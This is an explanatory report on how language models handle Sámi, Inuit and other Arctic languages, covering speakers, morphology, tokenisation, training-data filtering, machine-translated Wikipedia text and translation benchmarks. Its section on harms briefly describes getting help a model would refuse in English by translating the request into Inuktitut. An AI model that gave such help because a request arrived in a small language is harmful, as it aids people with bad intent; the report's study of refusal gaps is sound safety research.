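# Safety behavior of language models in Sámi, Inuit and other Arctic indigenous languages

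## The languages and the parts of a model's safety behavior

Indigenous peoples around the Arctic speak several dozen languages, including the Sámi languages of northern Europe and the Inuit languages of Alaska, Canada and Greenland. Nearly all of these are low-resource languages, meaning that too little digital text exists in them for a model to learn them as it learns English. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can still produce text in some of them, and people have started to use that text. A model's safety behavior in these languages includes whether it declines harmful requests, whether the filters around it catch abusive text and whether its answers are true. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of refusals or abuse filters in any Sámi or Inuit language. The evidence on refusals and filters comes from other low-resource languages, and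 how well it applies to the Arctic languages depends on the characteristics of those languages and on how developers build chatbots.

### The languages and their speakers

Nine Sámi languages have living speakers, according to the *About us* page of Finland's Sámi Parliament. All nine are related to Finnish and Estonian. They differ at least as much as French, Spanish and Italian do, according to *The Sámi Languages*, an exhibition text from UiT The Arctic University of Norway. For example, the Northern Sámi word *heargi* means a reindeer used for transport, while the related Southern Sámi word *hierkie* means a horse. Computer scientists sometimes describe Sámi as one language with dialects. *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (Paul, Buckchash and colleagues, 2024) does this, though its models were trained only on Northern Sámi. About nine in ten Sámi speakers speak Northern Sámi, but a good safety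 result in that language doesn't show that a model is safe in the other eight.

Sámi has official status in Norway and in some municipalities in Finland and Sweden. The constitutions of all three countries recognise the Sámi, and Finland's also guarantees them self-government over their language and culture in their homeland, as the Sámi Parliament notes.

In Canada, the Inuit languages are collectively called Inuktut. Statistics Canada's *Indigenous Language Families* (2025) reports that 42,800 people could hold a conversation in Inuktut in 2021, and that 92 percent of them lived in Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in northern Canada. Their average age was 29, which is young for speakers of an indigenous language in Canada. That average almost entirely reflects Inuktitut speakers, since people with Inuinnaqtun as their mother tongue were 50 on average. Inuktitut is an official language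 of the territory of Nunavut.

Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, has been the sole official language of Greenland since 2009. *Greenland*, by the northern university network UArctic, reports around 55,000 speakers, some 10,000 of them in Denmark. Other estimates put the total at 57,000, roughly Greenland's whole population. The standard language is based on the western variety, so people from the east or the far north have to learn it in addition to their own variety.

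The Yupik languages of Alaska and the Russian far east belong to the same family as the Inuit languages. Gwich'in, spoken in Alaska and northwestern Canada, belongs to the unrelated Athabascan family. In Siberia, Tundra Nenets is the language of a reindeer-herding people, and Sakha (also called Yakut) is a Turkic language with about 450,000 speakers and official status in the Sakha Republic. Sakha has so many more speakers than the other languages that results for it are weak evidence about them.

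In the table, the figures for Northern, Inari and Skolt Sámi come from the Sámi Parliament, and those for the other Sámi languages come from UiT. The Canadian and Greenlandic figures come from Statistics Canada and UArctic. The Alaskan figures are estimates from the Alaska Native Language Preservation & Advisory Council's *Languages*, and the Nenets figure is from the 2020 Russian census, as cited in the online atlas entry *Tundra Nenets language*.

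| Language | Where | Speakers | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sámi | Norway, Sweden, Finland | 20,000–25,000 | Latin |
| Lule Sámi | Sweden, Norway | about 650 active users; up to 2,000 with some knowledge | Latin |
| Kildin Sámi | Russia | about 700 | Cyrillic |
| Southern Sámi | Norway, Sweden | just over 500 | Latin |
| Inari Sámi | Finland | about 400 | Latin |
| Skolt Sámi | mostly Finland | about 300 | Latin |
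| Greenlandic | Greenland, Denmark | about 55,000 | Latin |
| Inuktitut | Canada | 41,675 | syllabics and Latin |
| Inuinnaqtun | Canada | 790 | Latin |
| Inuvialuktun | Canada | 355 | Latin |
| Iñupiaq | Alaska | 500–1,500 highly proficient | Latin |
| Central Yup'ik | Alaska | 2,500–7,500 highly proficient | Latin |
| St. Lawrence Island Yupik | Alaska | 400–750 highly proficient | Latin |
| Gwich'in | Alaska, Canada | 50–200 highly proficient in Alaska | Latin |
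| Tundra Nenets | Russia | 23,506 by their own report | Cyrillic |

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The Alaskan council estimates the number of highly proficient speakers. It distrusts yes-or-no questions about speaking a language because a modest person who speaks well may answer no, while someone who knows a couple of hundred words may answer yes. Norway has no register of Sámi speakers, and the Endangered Languages Project's *North Saami* cites estimates from 10,000 to 25,000 for Norway alone.

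The Russian figures are the least reliable. *Language ecology of minority languages of Sakha (Yakutia)* (Gabdrakhmanova and Vakhtin, 2026) compares answers to different questions in the same census. For Yupik, which the census lists as "Eskimo", 810 people named it as their native language, 168 said they had command of it and 90 said they used it. Fieldwork suggests that far fewer than 168 can converse in it. Many respondents now take "native language" to mean the language of their people, whether or not they speak it. The gap also appears for Tundra Nenets, which 36,417 people named as their native language. Testing a chatbot requires people who can read and judge a full answer, and in several of these languages there may be only a few dozen.

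In Inuktitut syllabics, each full-sized character stands for a vowel or for a consonant plus a vowel, and the direction it faces shows which vowel. In ᐃᓄᒃᑎᑐᑦ (*Inuktitut*), for example, ᑎ is *ti*, and ᑐ, the same shape turned on its side, is *tu*. The small raised characters ᒃ and ᑦ are the consonants *k* and *t* without a vowel. Inuktitut is also written in the Latin alphabet, so the same sentence can reach a model in two scripts that have no characters in common.

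### Why one word has so many forms

Inuktitut and Greenlandic are polysynthetic languages, in which one long word can express what takes a sentence in English. A standard Inuktitut example is *tusaatsiarunnanngittualuujunga*, "I can't hear very well". It starts with the root *tusaa-* (hear) and adds *-tsiaq-* (well), *-junnaq-* (be able to), *-nngit-* (not), *-tualuu-* (very much) and *-junga* (I). The parts also change where they meet. The *q* of *-tsiaq-* and the *j* of *-junnaq-* merge into an *r*, and *-junnaq-* loses its final *q*, so a reader won't find all the parts in a dictionary as they appear in the word. *A Summary of the First Workshop on Language Technology for Language Documentation* (2020) describes a prototype online dictionary whose builders had to run each Inuktitut word through an analysis program first.

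If a language had 50 suffixes that combined freely, with at most two in a row, and 100 possible endings, one root would give (1 + 50 + 50²) × 100 = 255,100 words. Real suffixes do not combine freely, but the Inuit languages have several hundred of them and allow more than two in a row. In the related St. Lawrence Island Yupik, words commonly have up to three such suffixes between root and ending, and linguists have recorded as many as seven, according to *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020).

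Sámi words are shorter, and the difficulty comes more from the endings and how they change the stem. In Northern Sámi, "house" is *viessu*, "in the house" is *viesus*, "in my house" is *viesustan* and "into the house" is *vissui*. In *viesustan*, *-st-* marks the location, *-an* means "my", and the double *s* of the stem has become a single *s*. A program that searches a text for *viessu* will find none of the other three forms. *FST Morphology for the Endangered Skolt Sami Language* (2020) counts nearly 100 forms of a Skolt Sámi noun across number, case and possessor, and over 2.3 million forms for some 30,000 dictionary words.

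Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Developers usually choose the pieces by merging letter sequences that often occur together. *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data* (2022) calls the Greenlandic vocabulary "effectively limitless" and reduces it to 10,000 such pieces. The method doesn't use grammar, so it can split a suffix such as the negation *-nngit-* between two tokens, and a model that misses the negation will take the sentence to mean its opposite.

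### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin by gathering a very large body of text, mostly in English and other big languages, and cutting it into tokens. The model then predicts each next token from those before it. Paul and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(k₁, …, kₙ) = p(k₁) × p(k₂ | k₁) × … × p(kₙ | k₁, …, kₙ₋₁)

Here k₁ to kₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model so that the tokens that actually came next become a little more probable. In this first phase, the model learns grammar, vocabulary and most of what it can state about the world. The training doesn't reward truth or decency as such, so the model learns to produce a false statement or an insult when that is the likely continuation.

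In instruction training, the next stage, developers show the model many requests, each with a suitable answer, until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Safety training applies the same method to dangerous requests. People or other models write or rank answers to these requests, and developers adjust the model to favor the answers that decline. Most of these examples are in English and a few other large languages. Developers rely on the training carrying over to other languages, but whether it does in a language the model barely knows has to be tested.

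Refusal comes mainly from safety training. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that a model declines, and the refusal gap is the refusal rate in English minus the rate for the same requests in another language. In a hypothetical example, a model that declined 95 of 100 requests in English and 60 of the same 100 in Northern Sámi would have a refusal gap of 35 percentage points. The other 40 answers in Northern Sámi need not be dangerous, because a model may misinterpret part of a request and give a useless answer instead of refusing.

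A toxicity filter is a word list or a classifier (a small program trained to sort text) that removes or flags abusive text. Developers apply these filters to the training text before training, to users' messages and to the model's answers before they are shown. The filter is usually separate from the model, so a chatbot can produce text in a language for which its filter does not work. A word list that contains only dictionary forms will miss most of the forms people write, which is the same problem as with *viessu*.

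Factual reliability means how often a model's answers are true and how often it replies "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. The facts come from the first phase of training, and later training influences whether the model gives that reply or guesses. Language skill also affects reliability, because a model may learn a fact correctly from English text and still garble it in Greenlandic.

### Who uses the models, and in which language

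The clearest accounts of use come from Greenland and concern translation. The government there publishes most of its communication in both Greenlandic and Danish, and the country's institutions spend millions on translators every year. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes how the newspaper Sermitsiaq had its own translation tool built from its archive of articles in both languages. Its editor, Masaana Egede, said the market was too small for the big technology companies to invest in. General chatbots still became useful, and Polar Journal credits ChatGPT and similar models with changing what was available. For years before that, the tools had flaws and worked only between Danish and Greenlandic. Businesses also use AI for translation, and Lorentzen (2026) interviewed companies about this for a bachelor's thesis at the University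 of Greenland.

Speakers of Arctic languages, though, will often write to a chatbot in a bigger language. Almost everyone who could use a chatbot in Inuktitut can also use it in English. In Statistics Canada's *Inuktut in Nunavut* (2025), 81 percent of Inuit in the territory knew Inuktut and 93 percent knew English. Inuktut was the main language in 48 percent of cases at home but only 26 percent at work, where English was the main language in 57 percent. Schooling also encourages use of the bigger language. In Greenland, Danish replaces Greenlandic as the language of teaching by upper secondary school, and UArctic notes that many subjects still lack Greenlandic terms, so a question about tax or chemistry may be easier to ask in Danish. In Norway, speakers can use Northern Sámi in many dealings with the authorities only inside a designated administrative area. Nenets parents mostly speak Russian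 with their children because they see it as the way to an education and a career.

Switching languages is also a way around weak safety behavior, since a Greenlander who writes in Danish gets the refusals, filters and facts that the model has in Danish. People who speak only Greenlandic don't have this option. Sermitsiaq's *10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene* (2026) reports that they can complete just ten education programmes, according to a minister's answer to a question from the party Naleraq. This suggests that they also depend most on what a chatbot tells them in Greenlandic and have the fewest other sources to check it against.

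### Two kinds of harm

One way safety failures in a small language can do harm is by giving someone with bad intent help that the model would have refused in English. Someone who speaks no Inuktitut can use a translation tool to send a request in the language and translate the answer back, and the victims may live anywhere. The speakers themselves can also be targets. Signe Ravn-Højgaard, director of the Think Tank Digital Infrastructure, told Polar Journal that AI has made false information much cheaper to produce and spread, and that models like ChatGPT had become able to translate Greenlandic well within a few months. Until then, the language had given Greenlanders some protection because few outsiders could write it.

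Safety failures can also occur when nobody means any harm. A grandmother in Nunavik might ask how many tablets she may take and get a wrong number in fluent Inuktitut, or a filter might block a harmless question because it cannot process the language. These failures hurt ordinary speakers, and outsiders are unlikely to notice them.

The two need different measurements, a refusal rate for the first and factual reliability for the second, and progress on one can make the other worse. A model that learns better Greenlandic will give a grandmother in Nuuk a better answer, but it will also write better propaganda. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers in Inuit Nunangat, faced with the threat of malicious use, are continuing to build Inuktitut language technology and want it to stay in community ownership.

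## Where the training text comes from and what is wrong with it

Developers take most of their training text from the web, which has little text in the Arctic languages, and some of that is machine-translated. The best collections come from parliaments and Bible translators, so they contain plenty of budget debates and scripture but little about the things people ask a chatbot.

### How much text there is

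The best-documented collection is the Nunavut Hansard, the record of debates in Nunavut's Legislative Assembly. Joanis, Knowles and colleagues matched its Inuktitut and English versions sentence by sentence (*The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results*, 2020). Their corpus covers 687 debate days from April 1999 to June 2017, with 8.07 million words in Inuktitut and 17.33 million in English. The Assembly still publishes in syllabics (Legislative Assembly of Nunavut, *Nunavut Leadership Forum*, 2025), but the latest release of the corpus in OPUS, a public library of translated texts, ends in 2017 (OPUS, *Nunavut Hansard*).

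A model also learns less from eight million words of Inuktitut than from eight million words of English, because so many of the Inuktitut words are rare. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* counts 1.56 million distinct word forms in the Inuktitut Hansard and 59,000 in the English one. Each form occurs on average 7 times in the Inuktitut text and 344 times in the English. An Inuktitut Bible adds about 460,000 words, but each of its forms occurs fewer than four times on average.

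Until about 2005, the Hansard's Inuktitut text was a translation of the English version, even where a member had spoken Inuktitut. Since then, transcribers have written down either the speeches or the live interpretation. The spelling tends to follow the dialect of northern Baffin Island, and Joanis and colleagues warn against taking any sentence as typical of a particular variety. They hired two first-language speakers to match the Inuktitut and English text of six days of debate by hand, then had them review the passages on which they disagreed. The two marked 41 percent of these passages as incomplete or incorrect translations. These were the difficult passages, so the rate for the whole corpus is probably lower.

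For Northern Sámi, *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) describes a crawl that started from the external links on the Sámi Wikipedia and followed further links to pages in the language. The crawler skipped sites that forbid crawling, which is a weaker check than asking the writers for permission. The paper reports about 13 million words, apparently for this crawl alone. It also used SIKOR, a text collection from Sámi language technologists in Norway, and an existing multilingual collection. Norway's NorLLM models use more Sámi text. According to *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), Sámi grew from nothing to 0.155 percent of the Norwegian part of their training text. The whole corpus has 88.45 billion tokens, so the Sámi share is at most about 137 million tokens, and a Sámi word usually takes several tokens.

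The smaller Sámi languages have almost no training text. Paul and colleagues found that Northern Sámi made up more than 95 percent of the Sámi text they could collect. At that ratio, a collection with 13 million words of Northern Sámi would have fewer than 700,000 words in all the other Sámi languages combined.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages for anyone to use, reports that Greenlandic makes up 0.0009 percent of its September 2025 crawl, or nine pages in a million. Danish makes up 0.4432 percent, nearly 500 times as much, though it has only about 100 times as many speakers. Faroese has roughly as many speakers as Greenlandic but five times its share. The crawl leaves out text that is not openly online, which may include much of the newspaper archive that Sermitsiaq used for its translation tool.

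Some of the text from Russia exists only on paper. People on both sides of the Bering Strait speak St. Lawrence Island Yupik, which is called Chaplinski Yupik on the Russian side. *A Digital Corpus of St. Lawrence Island Yupik* (2021) describes the digitisation of all the Yupik material at a school in Gambell, Alaska, and reports that about 65 catalogued documents in the state's native language archive had not been scanned. The archive also holds uncatalogued Yupik texts, mostly from the Soviet period and in Cyrillic. A model can't learn from these archived texts until someone scans them and corrects the results.

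InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reports that the English Wikipedia alone has 5.2 billion words. The figures in the table are in different units, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Language | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Sámi | web crawl | about 13 million words |
| Other Sámi languages together | public collections | under 5% of all Sámi text |
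| Inuktitut | Nunavut Hansard, 1999–2017 | 8.07 million words |
| Inuktitut | Bible | about 460,000 words |
| Greenlandic | Common Crawl, September 2025 | 0.0009% of pages |
| St. Lawrence Island Yupik | Alaskan archive | about 65 catalogued documents, unscanned in 2021 |
| Danish | FineWeb2, a filtered web crawl | 28 billion words |
| English | Wikipedia | 5.2 billion words |
| English | Common Crawl, 2013–2024 | about 40% of documents |

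Large models train on trillions of tokens. At a generous five tokens per word, the whole Inuktitut Hansard comes to 40 million tokens, or 0.004 percent of one trillion.

### From web crawl to training set

A raw web crawl is full of menus, advertisements, spam and duplicates, and it has no reliable language labels. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into separate training sets for more than a thousand languages. Their program drops adult sites by web address, extracts the text from each page, identifies its language, removes near-duplicates and then filters for quality. They tested the design on nine languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Turkish, but none from the Arctic. The claims below about Sámi and Inuit text are therefore mostly inferred from how these steps work.

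Text can be lost before anyone tries to identify its language. The early Inuktitut Hansard used a font that displayed ordinary Latin characters as syllabics, so the text looked right on screen and on paper, but the file contained the Latin characters. Standard software extracts the words for "Legislative Assembly of Nunavut" as "kNK5 moZos3=x". Joanis and colleagues could repair this because they had the original Word files, which recorded the font. A crawler that keeps only plain text will either discard such a page as gibberish or, worse, leave the gibberish in the training text.

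#### Language identification

The usual language identifier is a small, fast program that classifies text by its short sequences of letters. It can only assign the labels it has, so pages in any other language are discarded or labeled as the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages, compared with 176 for an older, widely used tool. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a similar corpus for minority languages, adds that the identifier overestimates the probability of languages that dominated its training data. A doubtful page is therefore more likely to be labeled as one of those languages.

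Mislabeling pages from a large language as a small one does more damage than the reverse. FineWeb2 has 36.7 million Finnish documents. Suppose that the language identifier mistakes one Finnish page in 10,000 for Inari Sámi, and that it finds all 400 real Inari Sámi pages on the web. The "Inari Sámi" set then has about 3,700 Finnish pages and 400 real ones, which makes it 90 percent Finnish. These numbers are made up except for the Finnish total, but the outcome is realistic. Penedo and colleagues report that false positives from a large related language sometimes make up more than 90 percent of a small language's data.

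Even the finished sets do not appear to be clean. Their published statistics list 506 million words of Middle High German, which went out of use around 1500. That is nearly as many as for Norwegian Nynorsk and more than the surviving medieval texts contain, so most of this text is presumably not Middle High German.

The language identifier gives each page a confidence score, and developers set a minimum score. FineWeb2 sets it for each language at the median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For about a third of the languages, Penedo and colleagues then had to add another check. They listed words that are common in the language and rare elsewhere, and removed pages with none of these words unless the web address pointed to the language. In a small manual audit, this raised the share of correctly labelled pages by almost 30 percent for some languages. The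 word check should work less well for Inuktitut, where a short, genuine page may not contain any of the listed words.

Using several language identifiers at once has a similar drawback. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenLID-v3* that combining them makes the labels more accurate but loses a substantial part of the text in low-resource languages. This loss matters little to a developer with billions of Danish pages, but it may matter a great deal for a language with a few hundred.

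#### Removing copies

To find near-copies, the program cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words and compares a sample of the runs. If two pages have a share *s* of their runs in common, FineWeb2's settings give this probability of treating them as copies:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That gives a 92 percent chance of a match for *s* = 0.8 and 5 percent for *s* = 0.5. But five words of Inuktitut hold about as much content as eleven words of English, judging by the two versions of the Hansard. Suppose two 50-word Inuktitut pages made from one template describe different villages and differ in five scattered words. Each changed word spoils five runs, so the pages share only 30 percent of their runs, and the program will almost never match them. In English, the same pages would be about 107 words long and share 61 percent of their runs, which gives a 24 percent chance of a match. Template pages,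 which automatic tools produce in bulk, are therefore more likely to survive deduplication in Inuktitut than in English.

#### Quality filtering

The quality filters are simple rules about word length, repetition, punctuation and common words. The well-known English rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model reject a page if its words average more than ten characters. Joanis and colleagues print a typical Hansard sentence about language revitalisation in both scripts. Its eight words average 14 characters in Latin letters and nine in syllabics, so the word-length rule would reject a page of such sentences only if it were in Latin letters.

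Another common rule requires a page to contain at least two very frequent words, such as "the" and "of" in English. Inuktitut often uses suffixes where English uses separate words like these, so its pages contain fewer such words.

Developers know that filtering limits set for English don't suit other languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a dataset in more than 2,200 languages that was cleaned without fixed limits, by removing documents that looked unusual within each language. FineWeb2 adjusts its limits to each language, and several of its filters use that language's Wikipedia as the model of normal text. Both methods depend on most of the reference text being good. Penedo and colleagues had trouble with this when building FineWeb2, because some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words got onto the lists of common words for those languages. If a Wikipedia is full of machine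 translations, the filter is more likely to keep pages that resemble them.

The finished FineWeb2 dataset has 1,868 sets, each for one language in one script. In 70 percent of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. It therefore matters a lot who writes a small language's Wikipedia.

### Wikipedia in Greenlandic, Inuktitut and Inari Sámi

When Kenneth Wehr, who had studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia in about 2021, it had some 1,500 articles, nearly all contributed by people who didn't speak the language, as MIT Technology Review reported in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). A growing number of these contributors had pasted in machine translations. One article gave the population of Canada as 41, and others contained strings of letters that were not words. Wehr began by deleting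 almost everything.

On 12 September 2025, a member of the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions announced that it had accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-made text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. One administrator with academic training in the language had been deleting the nonsense alone, but the deletions did not bring in Greenlandic writers. The committee also noted that attitudes to the project in Greenland seemed negative. It sent the remaining content to the Incubator, a site where Wikipedia editions can develop before they open or after they close.

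Deleting a page from Wikipedia doesn't remove it from earlier copies. FineWeb2 draws on crawls going back to 2013, so it may well still contain pages that Wehr deleted, and a developer who downloads it can't easily check.

MIT Technology Review also audited the Inuktitut Wikipedia and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages with more than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. People often shorten this result to "two-thirds machine-made", but the estimate excludes the many very short pages and counts a page even if a person wrote most of it. Suppose 67 of 100 longer pages of equal length contain machine text. The machine-written share of all the text on those 100 pages could be 13 percent, if a machine wrote one-fifth of each of the 67, or as high as 67 percent, if it wrote them entirely. Both are compatible with the audit, so a developer can't use it to determine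 how much of the text is bad.

Such pages have also become easier to make since Google Translate added Inuktut, in both syllabics and Latin letters, in autumn 2024. According to Indigenous Watchdog, a speaker named Napayok found it good for single words but told people to have anything complicated double-checked. People who fill a Wikipedia in a language they can't read have no way to check the translations.

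Large Wikipedia editions have the same problem, but they have more people to notice it than the Greenlandic edition, where one person did the checking. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how the organisation OKA paid contributors to translate articles with language models. One draft, on a French noble family, cited a book page that did not mention the family. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor, looked up the page and then checked more of the translations. Editors later restricted the translators.

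A language with few speakers can still have a well-written Wikipedia. Inari Sámi has about 400 speakers, yet its Wikipedia has some 6,400 articles, and a fluent speaker has copy-edited each one, according to the same MIT Technology Review article. Organisation seems to make the difference. An Inari Sámi language association backs the edition and prefers quality to quantity, schools use it, and young people look up new words there. Copy-editing does more to ensure good Inari Sámi than accurate content, and 6,400 articles are still very little for training a model. But this Wikipedia would work as a reference for a quality filter, as FineWeb2 assumes every Wikipedia does.

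### What happens when machine text goes back into training

The fear in the magazine's title is of a loop. A model learns from bad Greenlandic and writes more of it, people put the result online, and the next model learns from that. The arithmetic of dilution is simple. Let *H* be the amount of human text and *M* the amount of machine text that each round adds. After *n* rounds, the human share is:

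H / (H + nM)

The second column of the table shows the result of adding 4 million machine-written words per round to 8 million words of human text, about the size of the Inuktitut Hansard. The third shows the result if machine output grows faster, with each round adding half as much text as already exists, so that the human share falls by a third each time.

| Rounds | Human share, 4 million words added each time | Human share, total grows by half each time |
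|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 4% |

New human text slows the decline in the human share but doesn't stop it. The Hansard grew by about 440,000 Inuktitut words a year between 1999 and 2017. If each round takes a year and machines add 4 million words per round, the human share still falls towards 10 percent. In English, 4 million extra words would not be noticeable.

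It is well established that machine-made pages got into the Greenlandic and Inuktitut Wikipedias in large numbers, and that the standard pipelines take in Wikipedia and even adjust their filters to it. The rest of the loop, in which these pages make later models worse, is still only a fear. Nobody appears to have traced a model's mistakes in Greenlandic or Inuktitut back to the pages, or shown that a newer model writes either language worse because of them. In at least one case the opposite happened, and the translation tools for Greenlandic improved while the bad pages were online. The Greenlandic Wikipedia was also tiny, so it would hardly affect a developer with access to government documents or a newspaper archive. Developers who rely on web crawls alone are at greater risk.

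Experiments in English give some idea of what to expect. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive text. That would be serious for Inuktitut, where most word forms are rare. But in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stayed limited when they kept the original human text and added the machine text to it. The example above also keeps its 8 million human words in the collection.

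The reassuring results from the English experiments may not carry over to the Arctic languages, because those experiments began with plenty of good text and with models that could already write English. A collection of Greenlandic text may be small and contain nonsense from the start. To test this directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training text included the machine-translated pages, then have fluent speakers compare what the models write.

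## How well current models read and write these languages

Open models translate out of Northern Sámi better than into it, and most of those tested could do neither usefully without extra training. The strongest commercial chatbots may do much better, but none appears to have a published Northern Sámi score. The Inuit languages have had even less testing. They are also at a disadvantage when software cuts the text into tokens, before the model processes it.

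### Tokens and what they cost

A tokeniser, the program that does the cutting, works from a fixed list of pieces. Developers build the list mostly from text in large languages, so common English words get a piece of their own while Inuktitut words usually have to be assembled from fragments. The standard measure is:

tokens per word = number of tokens ÷ number of words

A typical tokeniser splits the five words of "I can't hear very well" into six tokens, or 1.2 per word, because it breaks "can't" in two. The Inuktitut version, *tusaatsiarunnanngittualuujunga*, is one word of 30 letters. Splitting it into its grammatical parts (*tusaa-tsia-runna-nngit-tualuu-junga*) would also give six tokens. A tokeniser that has only three-letter pieces for the word would produce ten (*tus-aat-sia-run-nan-ngi-ttu-alu-uju-nga*). None of these ten is a grammatical part, and the negation *nngit* is spread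 over three of them.

In syllabics, the same word is ᑐᓵᑦᓯᐊᕈᓐᓇᙱᑦᑐᐊᓘᔪᖓ, which has 15 characters. Computers normally store each character as three bytes, and a tokeniser with no pieces for syllabics splits the word into single bytes. The table shows how many sentences of this length would fit into 100,000 tokens. Except in the English row, the token splits are illustrative and not the output of a particular product.

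| Text | Where the tokeniser cuts | Tokens | Sentences per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | mostly whole words | 6 | 16,700 |
| Inuktitut, Latin letters | between grammatical parts | 6 | 16,700 |
| Inuktitut, Latin letters | every three letters | 10 | 10,000 |
| Inuktitut, syllabics | every character | 15 | 6,700 |
| Inuktitut, syllabics | every byte | 45 | 2,200 |

Developers usually charge by the token. At $10 per million tokens, 10,000 such sentences would cost 60 cents in English and $4.50 in syllabics split into bytes. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long report that fits in English may not fit in Inuktitut.

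Tokens per word exaggerates the difference, though, because Inuktitut needs fewer words to say the same thing. Comparing total tokens for the same text in both languages is fairer. The English version of the Nunavut Hansard has more than twice as many words as the Inuktitut version. If the English averages 1.2 tokens per word, the Inuktitut takes more tokens in total only if it averages more than about 2.6 per word. At five tokens per word, it takes nearly twice as many tokens as the English.

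How text is split also affects what a model learns. When text is split into bytes, every Inuktitut syllabic character starts with the same byte, so about a third of the model's predictions teach it almost nothing about the language. The model has to learn how bytes form characters before it can learn how characters form words, and it has very little text to learn either from. What it learns from syllabics may not help much with Inuktitut written in Latin letters.

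### Translation between Finnish and Northern Sámi

In *How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?*, the most detailed recent test, Sälevä and Lignos (2026) had open models translate 2,000 general sentences from a UiT collection and 151 news sentences from the Finnish broadcaster YLE, in both directions.

Their main metric, BLEU, compares a translation with one by a person. It takes the shares of single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the human version (p₁ to p₄) and combines them:

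BLEU = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BLEU also lowers the score of translations that are too short. It heavily penalizes wrong endings, which matters most in languages that have many of them. Suppose a ten-word translation matches the human one except for the ending of the fifth word. The shares of matching single words and two-, three- and four-word runs are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and the score is 66. If the fourth and seventh words have wrong endings instead, no run of four words matches and the sentence gets 0. Published scores pool the counts over the whole test set, so they rarely reach zero, but a system with a low BLEU score can still produce translations that a reader would understand.

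A second metric, chrF, counts matching runs of characters and is more forgiving, sometimes too forgiving. *Viesustan* ("in my house") and *viesustat* ("in your house") share six of their seven three-letter runs, so confusing them lowers the chrF score only slightly even though the meaning changes.

These are the BLEU scores:

| Model | Finnish to Sámi, general | Finnish to Sámi, news | Sámi to Finnish, general | Sámi to Finnish, news |
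|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400 10B | 10.75 | 9.59 | 25.68 | 17.64 |
| MADLAD-400 10B, fine-tuned | 28.28 | 14.88 | 42.00 | 23.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B, most probable token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B, random sampling | 4.49 | 3.37 | 9.96 | 6.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 12.49 | 5.93 | 14.66 | 6.12 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | 4.47 | 4.34 | 8.61 | 5.55 |
| Aya 101 13B | 2.13 | 0.88 | 2.73 | 2.40 |
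| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size didn't decide the outcome, because the largest model, Aya Expanse, was among the worst. Release date didn't either, because MADLAD-400 is the oldest model in the table. But MADLAD-400 is the only one of the original five model families that explicitly supports both languages.

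Gemma 3's zeros understate its ability in Northern Sámi. The model produced nothing usable when the program always chose the most probable next token, but when the program drew tokens at random according to their probability, Gemma 3 did about as well as the smaller MADLAD model on some of the tests. A safety test that used only one such setting could likewise record a model as harmless in a language because of that setting.

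Fine-tuning (further training) on 25,106 sentence pairs raised MADLAD-400's score from Finnish into Sámi by 17.5 points on the general sentences but only 5.3 on the news. The training pairs came from the same collection as the general test, so the news result is a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar text. Adding some 463,000 pairs with machine-made Finnish gave the 10B model a smaller gain into Sámi than the human-made pairs alone, and made its translation into Finnish worse than without any fine-tuning. The comparison isn't quite even, because that model went through the larger set only once but through the human-made pairs three times.

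Sälevä and Lignos conclude that unmodified mainstream multilingual models are unsuitable for this language pair. This holds for the open models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters, but it may not hold for far larger commercial models.

### Small models that nearly match GPT-5.2, but not in Sámi

*The Two Towers for Estonian-Centric and Finno-Ugric Machine Translation* (Fishel and Yankovskaya, 2026) presents two translation models from Estonia with only 2 and 9 billion parameters. The larger one, Tähetorn, nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on many tests. On one Estonian-to-English test set, for example, Tähetorn scored 0.967 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.972 on a metric that runs from 0 to 1.

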